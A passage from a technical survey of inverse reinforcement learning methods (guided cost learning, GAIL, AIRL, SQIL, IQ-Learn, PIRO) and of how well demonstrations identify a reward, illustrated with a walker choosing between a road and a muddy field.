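Here $\pi_\theta$ is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Each update raises the reward where the expert visits and lowers it where $\pi_\theta$ visits. With a linear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is the feature vector, and the update is feature matching again. The second average is hard to compute because it requires solving a new forward problem at every update. Methods for neural rewards differ mainly in how they avoid finishing this inner loop.

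### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact solution with samples. (A cost is a negative reward.) The hard part of the maximum-entropy likelihood is $Z$, the sum of $\exp(\text{return})$ over all possible paths. If the learner draws $M$ paths $\tau_j$ from some distribution $q$, it can estimate the sum by

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(r_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

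where $r_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward along the path. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that some paths turn up more often than others. Any $q$ that can produce every path gives the right answer on average, but a poor choice needs a great many samples.

For the walker with returns of −3 and −4.39, $Z$ is about 0.062. If $q$ is a fair coin, each trip by road contributes 0.100 and each trip across the field 0.025, and only the average over many trips comes close to $Z$. If $q$ takes the road 80% of the time, every trip contributes 0.062, so one trip is enough. The best sampling distribution is therefore the soft-optimal policy, which the learner was trying to avoid computing.

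Guided cost learning therefore improves the policy and the reward together:

1. The robot runs its current policy and adds the resulting paths to all the earlier ones.
2. The learner updates the reward, using the demonstrations and the sampled paths.
3. The learner improves the policy slightly under the new reward, with a limit on how far it can move, and returns to step 1.

Two penalties keep the network from fitting the demonstrations in odd ways. One penalizes sudden changes in the slope of the cost along a path. The other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration, which suits tasks that end at a goal.

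Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a real PR2 robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving the robot's arm. In one task, the robot had to place a dish gently into a slot in a rack. A hand-written cost for this task led the robot to crack a plate. In the other, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. Guided cost learning succeeded in 100% of attempts with the dish and 84.7% with the almonds, while an earlier method that did not adapt its samples succeeded in 0% and 10%, respectively. A simpler cost without the neural network never succeeded at pouring. These results are now dated, and they include no comparison with a cloned policy.

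### Matching the expert's occupancy measure

In the same year, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner that only wants to act like the expert should infer a reward at all. They started from min-max IRL and allowed any reward function whatsoever. In terms of occupancy measures $d(s,a)$, the problem is

$$\min_r \max_\pi \Big[\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big(d_\pi(s,a) - d_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big) + H(\pi)\Big]$$

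where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy. The problem has enough convexity to allow the minimum and the maximum to change places, so that the policy comes first and the reward second. Suppose the policy visits some pair more often than the expert does. Lowering the reward of that pair then lowers the score without limit. If the policy visits a pair too rarely, raising its reward has the same effect. Only a policy with $d_\pi = d_{\pi_E}$ avoids this. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers for these constraints, one for each pair.

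An occupancy measure also determines its policy, because $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ in which the policy takes action $a$. Inferring an unrestricted reward and then optimising it therefore returns the expert's policy. This procedure is equivalent to feature matching with a separate feature for every state-action pair.

Exact matching is useless with a limited number of demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state–action pair that doesn't occur in them, which is most pairs. Ho and Ermon relax the requirement by adding a penalty on the reward. Each choice of penalty corresponds to a way of measuring the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. A penalty that allows only linear rewards of limited size gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with a bonus for randomness. Ho and Ermon's own penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence,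 a standard distance between distributions that a classifier can estimate.

### GAIL

The resulting method, GAIL, borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns to fool a classifier that tries to tell its images from real ones. GAIL's classifier, the discriminator $D(s,a)$, estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. The two play the game

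$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

In each round, the learner runs its policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes one policy step with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward. The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far the policy moves. The learner doesn't fully optimise either the policy or the discriminator before updating the other, so there is no inner loop.

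The best possible discriminator is $d_{\pi_E}/(d_{\pi_E}+d_\pi)$. Suppose that at the gate the expert walker takes the road 80% of the time and the learner 50%. The discriminator then outputs $0.8/1.3 \approx 0.62$ for the road and $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$ for the field. The rewards are 0.96 and 0.34, so the learner shifts towards the road.

In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The experts were policies that TRPO had trained on the true reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100%, GAIL scored at least 70% in almost every case. Cloning did well on several running tasks if it had enough demonstrations, but it never got above 60% on the humanoid, where GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.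 GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as TRPO had needed to train the expert. The results are evidence that a large amount of practice can substitute for demonstrations.

### Why the discriminator is not a reward

When GAIL succeeds completely, the learner and the expert are indistinguishable, so the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair and the reward is about 0.69 at every step. In a task that never ends, this makes all policies equally good. In the walker's task, it would make a new learner choose the longest route home, regardless of mud. The useful information was in how the reward changed during training, and only the policy retains it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis therefore class GAIL as a way of copying behaviour, like cloning, rather than as IRL.

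Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that it keeps something useful at the end. Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The learner's own policy $\pi$ is already available, so only $f$ has to be trained. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$, the learned function plus a bonus for randomness. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $\exp f = \pi_E$, so $f = \log\pi_E$.

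This is the same reward that a cloned policy supplies, so it doesn't carry over when the walker's field dries out. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping. They can account for the part of $f$ that reflects where actions lead, which leaves $g$ as the reward to use in a new environment.

The split works only if $g$ depends on the state alone. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. A function of $s$ can contain such a term only if $\Phi$ has the same value in every state that could follow $s$. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in a single step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, $\Phi$ must be constant, so $g$ can differ from the true reward only by a constant.

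The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the proof that AIRL itself recovers it assumes deterministic transitions. The walker's task fails two of these conditions, because the mud depends on the walker's action at the gate and only home and the first point on the road are linked. Letting the walker stand still at every point would link all the states, but the reward would still depend on the action. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must be a function of the state alone if it is to keep its optimal policy under every possible change in the transitions.

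### Testing AIRL on a damaged robot

Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. Its old gait no longer worked, so it had to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. The table compares a copied policy with new policies trained on inferred rewards. GAN-GCL is an adversarial version of guided cost learning that judges whole paths instead of single steps.

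| What the damaged ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy from the undamaged ant | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL's reward, state only | −43.4 |
| AIRL's reward, state only | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

This is direct evidence for the old argument that a reward can still be useful after a change that makes a policy fail. But the inferred reward was much less effective than the true reward, which led to a score more than twice as high. In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With state-action rewards, the point followed its old path into the wall.

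AIRL had no advantage over GAIL when the environment stayed the same. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239 on the undamaged ant and GAIL scored 1,359, against 1,538 for the expert. Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards can also lower its score, which fell from 1,840 to 892 on HalfCheetah. These experiments did not include cloning.

### What each method matches

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) puts these methods into a common framework. A moment is the average of a function over a policy's episodes, and feature expectations are one example. If a learner matches the expert's moments for every function in a class that includes the true reward, it earns the same return as the expert. Imitation methods differ in which functions they match and in whether they use states visited by the expert, the learner or both.

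| Functions matched | States | What the learner needs | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Learner's and expert's | Practice | $\epsilon H$ |
| Learner's action values | Expert's | Recordings only | $\epsilon H^2$ |
| Expert's action values | Learner's | Practice and an expert to ask | $\epsilon u H$ |

Here $\epsilon$ is the average mismatch per step, constants aside, and $u$ is the cost of a single error when the expert takes over afterwards, as in the analysis of DAgger. GAIL belongs in the top row and DAgger in the bottom row.

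Suppose an expert walks 100 steps along a cliff and earns a reward of 1 per step. A copy of the expert steps over the edge with probability 0.1 on the first step and otherwise acts perfectly. Its average error over the expert's states is only 0.001 per step, yet it loses about 10 of the 100 units of reward on average. A discriminator also receives the copy's own episodes, in which the copy is at the bottom of the cliff in about 10% of steps, a mismatch of 0.1. If training reduced that mismatch to 0.001, the average loss would fall to about 0.1 units.

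The mismatch in the top row is harder to make small, so the table doesn't imply that GAIL always beats cloning. The bounds are also worst cases, and Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning with the log loss can avoid the quadratic growth.

### Imitation with constant rewards

Adversarial training can be unstable, because the learner's problem changes whenever the discriminator improves, and vice versa. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) removes the discriminator. The method fills a replay memory with demonstrations and gives each demonstrated step a reward of 1 and each of the learner's own steps a reward of 0. It then runs soft Q-learning, drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations.

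Unlike cloning, Q-learning gives the learner a reason to return to the expert's path after a mistake. It propagates the reward of 1 backwards through the value estimates, so actions that lead back to demonstrated states acquire higher values than actions that lead further away. Reddy and colleagues show that SQIL is nearly equivalent to cloning with a penalty on the size of the rewards that the policy implies. Computing those rewards uses the state transitions, which plain cloning ignores.

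SQIL did better than cloning and about as well as GAIL across four image-based games and three simulated control tasks. In the racing game, the learner started with its car at right angles to the track, a position which none of the demonstrations showed.

A drawback of SQIL's fixed rewards is that, as the learner improves, its own correct actions enter the memory with a reward of 0. Sampling equally from the demonstrations and the learner's own experience keeps the average reward for perfect imitation from falling below 0.5, and Reddy and colleagues advise stopping training when the loss settles. Swamy and colleagues attribute sharp drops in SQIL's performance to the fixed rewards and propose a variant that updates them as the policy changes.

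### One function for the reward and the policy

*IQ-Learn* (2021) avoids the inner loop by learning only a soft action-value function $Q$. The policy follows from it directly, with probabilities proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. So does the reward, by running the soft Bellman equation in reverse:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

For the walker, $Q$ is −3 for the road and −4.39 for the field, and the first point on the road has value −2. The implied rewards are $-3 - (-2) = -1$ and $-4.39 - 0 = -4.39$, which are correct. For a fixed policy, each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward and each reward to exactly one $Q$, so searching over action values covers every reward an ordinary method would search.

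The objective is to make the expert's total implied reward large relative to the value of the starting state. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to the cloning objective, as it was for min-max IRL. As in SQIL, an added penalty on the implied reward makes the method differ from cloning.

A drawback of learning only $Q$ is that it mixes what the expert wants with how the environment behaves. If the field dries out, the old $Q$ for the field is wrong, and the error carries over to the implied reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for learning a separate reward when the transitions may change.

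### Cloning first and finding the reward afterwards

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also avoids the adversarial game, but it produces a separate reward. Once someone has fixed the reward $g(s)$ of a reference action in each state, the learner works in three steps:

1. It clones the expert, which gives an estimate of $\log\pi(a \mid s)$.
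2. It estimates the action values $Q$ of always taking the reference action from the next step on, with $\log\pi(a \mid s) - g(s)$ as the reward. This is ordinary policy evaluation, which a few rounds of regression can carry out.
3. It sets the reward of each action to its $Q$, minus the $Q$ of the reference action, plus $g(s)$.

In the walker example, the reference action is taking the road, which has a known reward of −1 per step. The logarithm of the policy at the gate is −0.22 for the road and −1.61 for the field, and it is 0 further along the road. Working backwards gives $Q = 1$ and $Q = 2$ for the last two points on the road. At the gate, $Q$ is $-0.22 + 1 + 2 = 2.78$ for the road and $-1.61 + 1 = -0.61$ for the field. The inferred reward for the field is $-0.61 - 2.78 - 1 = -4.39$, which matches the true reward. The method never solves a forward problem with a changing reward.

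The method depends on having enough data about the reference action and on an expert who tries every action fairly often. If the expert almost never takes some action, a small error in its estimated probability becomes a large error in the logarithm. The paper also allows a known average reward over several actions in place of a single reference action. In simulations with 200 demonstrations and a rare reference action, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common reference action, the errors were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. The experiments don't test whether a policy trained on the recovered reward beats the clone from the first step.

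### PIRO

The existing method ML-IRL also avoids the inner loop, by alternating one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. Chen and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee progress at every step, and they propose limiting how much the reward changes, as TRPO and PPO limit changes in the policy.

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy for $r_\theta$. Let $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be an approximation that changes the reward but keeps the previous policy. Chen and colleagues prove that

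$$\ell(\theta) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\max_{s,a}|r_\theta(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)|$$

The two sides are equal at the old parameters, so a learner that maximises the right-hand side and solves each forward problem exactly never lowers the likelihood. This scheme is called trust region reward optimisation (TRRO).

The guarantee has little practical use. If no reward changes by more than $\epsilon$, then $\ell_{\text{old}}$ can rise by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because the discounted visits of the expert and of the old policy each add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. But the paper's constant $C$ is larger than $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The penalty always exceeds the gain, so the best update under the guarantee is to leave the reward unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large to be practical. Small enough gradient steps still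 raise the likelihood, but the theorem doesn't help in choosing their size.

The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces $C$ with a coefficient that it adjusts during training to keep changes in the reward near a chosen size. It also trains the policy for only a few rounds of soft actor-critic each time. The proof doesn't cover this version, so the support for it comes from experiments.

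The table gives average scores over five runs. The learners had one demonstration for each running task and ten for the last task, in which a simulated hand turns a pen.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 384 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
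| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Pen | 1,063 | 44 | −9 | −594 | −752 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO beat cloning by a wide margin on every task. But learning from a single demonstration is hard for cloning, and PIRO could also train in the simulator. On the running tasks, PIRO scored only 1% to 18% higher than ML-IRL, so most of its improvement over cloning there did not come from limiting changes in the reward. PIRO's advantage over ML-IRL was much larger on three maze tasks. In the smallest maze, PIRO scored 25.7, ML-IRL 4.2, cloning 8.8 and the expert 35.6.

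GAIL's scores on the ant and the humanoid are far below those Ho and Ermon reported in 2016. The experts and demonstrations were different, and Chen and colleagues used the same batch sizes and numbers of training steps for all methods, which may not have suited GAIL. Adversarial methods are sensitive to such settings, so a low score in someone else's comparison is weak evidence against them. PIRO was much slower than GAIL, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14.

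### Exploiting errors in a learned reward

A learned reward is reliable only near its training data, which come from the expert and from the learner's own successive policies. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and some of its outputs will be too high. A policy that maximises the reward tends to end up where the reward is overestimated, just as taking the maximum over noisy action values biases Q-learning upward.

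In the walker's task, for example, maximum-entropy IRL reproduced the 80/20 split with a reward that was positive for every step. If someone then opened a circular path that starts and ends at the gate, a learner maximising the inferred reward would walk round it forever and never go home.

Finn and colleagues saw a less extreme version on their robot. The 84.7% success rate at pouring was for policies trained jointly with the cost at the cup's new position. When they instead kept the finished cost and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34%. In the dish task, the finished cost worked every time. They concluded that for complex movements the learned cost explained the demonstrations only locally, and that it may be better to keep the policy and discard the cost.

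The most direct remedy is to keep training the reward on the learner's own behaviour. If the walker's learner circled the new path during training, its episodes would contain far more than the expert's average of 2.6 steps, and the next update would lower the reward for steps. GAIL, AIRL and guided cost learning all correct the reward this way during training. But the correction stops when training stops, so it protects the policy more than anyone who later reuses the reward.

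Other remedies restrict the reward, such as guided cost learning's smoothness penalty and AIRL's state-only reward. SQIL and PIRO discourage high rewards for actions that don't appear in the demonstrations. But a reward near zero isn't always low enough to discourage an unfamiliar step. If every familiar step has a reward of −1, an unfamiliar step with a reward of 0 looks best.

A method can also restrict the policy, for instance by penalising it for leaving the demonstrated states or departing from a clone. Chen and colleagues cite an offline version of ML-IRL that does this, and a method called CLARE that makes the reward itself conservative. Both are meant for learners that can't practise and so can't find errors in their reward. However, the more tightly a method holds the policy to familiar behaviour, the less the reward can help in new situations.

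Chen and colleagues tested PIRO's reward on a simulated lunar lander, adding random wind after they had inferred the reward. A new policy trained on that reward generally coped with the wind, although some of the example landings failed.

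## What behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward

Some errors in an inferred reward come from having too few demonstrations, and others would remain with any number of them. To isolate the second kind, suppose the learner has unlimited demonstrations and knows both the transition probabilities and the expert's decision rule, for instance that the expert is soft-optimal with $\beta = 1$. The learner then knows the expert's exact policy in every state the expert reaches, but it still can't choose between the weights (1, 3.39) and (0, 1.39), because both fit the walker's 80/20 split.

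### Potential shaping

These two rewards differ by potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state that is 0 where the episode ends, and add its discounted change to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

(The reward may now depend on the next state too.) Over an episode, the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

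In a task that never ends, $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ shrinks to 0 as $H$ grows, as long as $\Phi$ is bounded, so the result is the same. Shaping changes the return of every episode from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the optimal policies stay the same. It doesn't affect the bonus for randomness, so the soft-optimal policy doesn't change either. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result for optimal policies in 1999. It holds in every MDP because the proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

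For the walker, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps left by road, which is −3 at the gate, −2 and −1 at the two points along the road, and 0 at home. Shaping adds 1 to the reward for each step along the road and 3 to the reward for the field, which leads straight from the gate to home. The road's rewards of −1 become 0, and the field's reward of −4.39 becomes −1.39. These are the rewards for the weights (0, 1.39).

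Shaping is harmless in every MDP, but it interferes with transfer because the learner keeps only the resulting rewards and not the potential. Adding 3 to the field matches the change in $\Phi$ only while the road has three steps. If the road lengthens to five steps, the weights (0, 1.39) add 5 to the road's return but still 3 to the field's. No potential can produce this difference, because shaping adds the same total to every route between the same two points.

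### Other changes that behaviour cannot detect

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave the expert's behaviour unchanged. The table shows the main ones.

| Change to the reward | Optimal expert | Soft-optimal expert, known $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Undetectable | Undetectable |
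| Moving reward between possible next states, with the same average | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Any change to transitions that no episode can reach | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Making a bad action worse | Undetectable | Detectable |

The frozen pond illustrates the second row. The walker's reward was 0 if the ice held and −10 if it broke, each with probability one half. A reward of −5 in both cases gives the same average, and so does −10 if the ice holds and 0 if it breaks. If the ice thickens and holds 90% of the time, the three averages become −1, −5 and −9. With a return of −3 for the road, the predicted share of trips across the pond is then 88%, 12% or 0.2%. This ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action.

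The last two rows reflect the fact that an optimal expert never takes a worse action, so its behaviour doesn't show how much worse that action is. A soft-optimal expert occasionally takes worse actions, and their frequency shows how much worse they are. Skalse and colleagues show that Ramachandran and Amir's action-based model leaves the same ambiguity as the maximum-entropy model. Both models depend on knowing $\beta$.

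For a soft-optimal expert and a reward that depends on the state and action, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe everything that fits. Rearranging the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi_E(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

and any function $V$ at all will do. To see why, put this reward into the soft Bellman equation:

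$$\beta\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s')}{\beta}\Big) = \beta\log\sum_a\pi_E(a \mid s)\,e^{V(s)/\beta} = V(s)$$

So $V$ solves the equation. With a discount below 1 there is only one solution, and the policy that goes with it is $\pi_E$.

With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. The expert's action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they provide only 400 independent numbers. The missing 100 are the values $V(s)$. How often the expert takes an action depends on the immediate reward plus the value of where the action leads, and we can't separate the two by observing behaviour in a single environment. In 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended these results to continuous states and actions.

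### When the ambiguity matters

According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. It is therefore harmless for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the expert acted. If the expert is soft-optimal, it is also harmless for comparing any two policies in that environment, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount.

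An optimal expert's demonstrations provide much less information about the reward. If someone always takes the same road, their choices don't show which of several other routes they would take if it closed.

Predicting behaviour under new transitions or a new discount fails the test even for a soft-optimal expert. If the road lengthens from 3 steps to 5, the log-odds of taking it become $w_2 - 4w_1$ instead of $w_2 - 2w_1$:

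| What the learner uses | Share by road, 3 steps | Share by road, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (1, 3.39) | 80% | 35% |
| Weights (0, 1.39) | 80% | 80% |
| Weights (−0.55, 0.28) | 80% | 92% |
| Cloned policy that cannot see the road's length | 80% | 80% |

With the second reward, the learner does no better than the clone, despite the extra work of inferring a reward. With the third, which maximum-entropy IRL found when both weights started at 0, the learner does worse than the clone, because that reward gives the walker a positive amount for every extra step.

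Skalse and colleagues prove an equally discouraging general result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, for any average value, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly has that average in the new environment. Guaranteeing transfer therefore requires more varied demonstrations or an assumption about the reward.

### Demonstrations from several environments

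Watching the walker on both roads determines both weights. The 80% share on the short road gives $w_2 - 2w_1 = 1.39$, and the 35% share on the long road gives $w_2 - 4w_1 = -0.61$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $w_1 = 1$, so $w_2 = 3.39$.

Observing the walker under a different discount can also help distinguish the two sets of weights. With discount $\gamma$, the log-odds of taking the three-step road are $w_2 - (\gamma + \gamma^2)w_1$. If the walker becomes impatient and $\gamma$ falls to 0.5, the road's later steps matter less, so the true weights predict that the walker takes it 93% of the time, while the weights (0, 1.39) still predict 80%.

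Cao and colleagues proved the general version for two soft-optimal experts with the same reward but different transitions or discounts. Each expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping in its own environment, so the only undetectable changes are those that are shaping in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is always undetectable, since it is shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in each environment. The reward can therefore be recovered at best up to a constant, which doesn't matter in a task that never ends.

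A single expert with a deadline can provide a similar contrast. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters (if the final state has a known value), while earlier choices also reflect future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this contrast can determine a reward that stays the same over time, provided the possible paths through the states are varied enough.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check the two-expert condition by calculation. The learner writes down the linear equations that the two potentials must satisfy and computes the rank of their matrix. With $|S|$ states, a rank of $2|S|-1$ means that only constants remain undetermined. All 100 randomly generated problems they tried, each with 18 states and 5 actions, met the condition.

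However, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of their actions, as the weather does. The walker can't make the weather sunny, so they behave the same whether they enjoy sunny days a little or a lot. A learner that also can't change the weather doesn't need to know how much the walker enjoys them. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the observed experts also works in a new environment exactly when watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. In a simulated grid with changing winds, the behaviour of four experts who faced different wind patterns did not determine the reward, but a policy trained on the inferred reward was still optimal under a new pattern.

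### How different the environments must be

With real data the learner only has estimates of how often each route is chosen, and a second environment that differs only slightly from the first may not help. Suppose that, instead of a longer road, the second environment has a slightly drier field, with 0.95 units of mud. Under the true weights, the road is chosen 77.2% of the time there. If the learner's estimate of that share is one percentage point too high, it infers weights of about (0.43, 2.24). The same error in the environment with the five-step road gives (0.98, 3.34), which is close to the true weights.

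*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme example with two states, one good and one bad. Actions have no effect in the first environment and only a tiny effect in the second. The experts therefore act almost at random, and the exact negative of the true reward fits the behaviour of both almost perfectly. The rank condition holds however small the effect is. But in a third environment, one of the two actions in the good state leads to the bad state. With a discount of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, a learner with the true reward would choose that action 34% of the time, and one with the negated reward would choose it 64%.

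They call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if the policy it produces loses at most $\varepsilon$ under the true reward in every one of them. (For the walker on the longer road, the weights (0, 1.39) lose about 0.42, counting the bonus for randomness.) To measure how different two environments are, they use the angles between their sets of shaping changes, each of which is a flat subspace of the space of all rewards. The smallest angle is always 0, because both sets contain the constants. The second-smallest angle, $\theta_2$, shows how nearly the sets coincide elsewhere. If each expert falls short of optimal by at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the inferred reward, that reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to every environment with

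$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $c$ depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 90° to 10° makes the bound about 66 times weaker.

The bound is useful mainly for choosing environments, because for soft-optimal experts $1/c$ contains a factor that grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and $\beta = 1$, that factor alone is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The experiments followed the predicted pattern. In a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle, and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind.

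A reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment can still transfer if the environment changes only slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a reward transfers approximately to environments where the shaping changes to the reward are nearly the same as in the original. Transfer is therefore easy between similar environments, but demonstrations from dissimilar ones are better for learning a reward that works everywhere.

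Villin and colleagues split the error in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part that only a better set of training environments can reduce. They tested this on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the table shows its worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the first column, all the training environments differed from one another by similar amounts, while in the second, some were similar to each other and others were very different.

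| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the learner | 2.93 | 13.63 |

With a single training environment, cloning beat IRL in both columns, despite the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. RIME learns one policy from demonstrations in several environments and doesn't replan for each new environment. Its result suggests that much of the improvement in the first column came from the variety of the demonstrations. In the second column, IRL clearly beat cloning only when the learner chose the environments.

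In a separate test, the learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding.

These problems were small enough to solve exactly, and the learner had an accurate model of every environment. The results therefore provide little evidence about robots that must learn a reward from camera images.

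### Restricting the reward

A designer can also rule out some rewards in advance, but it matters which ones. The walker's reward has only two weights, and observing it in one environment still wasn't enough to determine them. Rolland and colleagues show a restriction working better in an economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Productivity changes independently of the firm's decisions, so the firm's behaviour can't determine a reward that could take any form. But if the reward is a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment, observing the firm under two levels of uncertainty about productivity determines all three weights exactly.

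AIRL relied on a reward that depends only on the state, and required all states to be linked. Cao and colleagues point out that linking is not sufficient in general. If only one action is available, chance can link all the states, but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward. Linking is the right condition if transitions are deterministic, or if the actions in each state give the expert enough independent control over which state comes next.

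Placing a false restriction on the reward can be worse than placing none. For example, a state-only reward can fit the walker's 80/20 split by giving 0.69 to each of the two points along the road. If the two extra points on the longer road get the same reward, it predicts that the walker will take the road 94% of the time. For some policies, the learner can detect the mistake because no state-only reward fits, but it can't detect it from the walker's policy because one does.

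### Choosing a reward without more evidence

Without further demonstrations or reliable restrictions, the learner still has to choose a policy. It could optimise any reward that fits the behaviour, at the risk of picking the wrong one, or minimise the worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. The second option may produce a very cautious policy and is generally hard to compute. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes minimising the average loss instead. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this is equivalent to maximising return under the average of the rewards that fit, their centroid.

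The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal before the learner has seen any behaviour. The paper instead limits the size of the values and advantages that a reward produces, and proves that this treats the expert's possible policies equally. For an optimal expert with a deterministic policy, the resulting centroid gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other in each state the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert that can reach every state, the centroid is $\log\pi_E(a \mid s)$, up to scaling and a constant.

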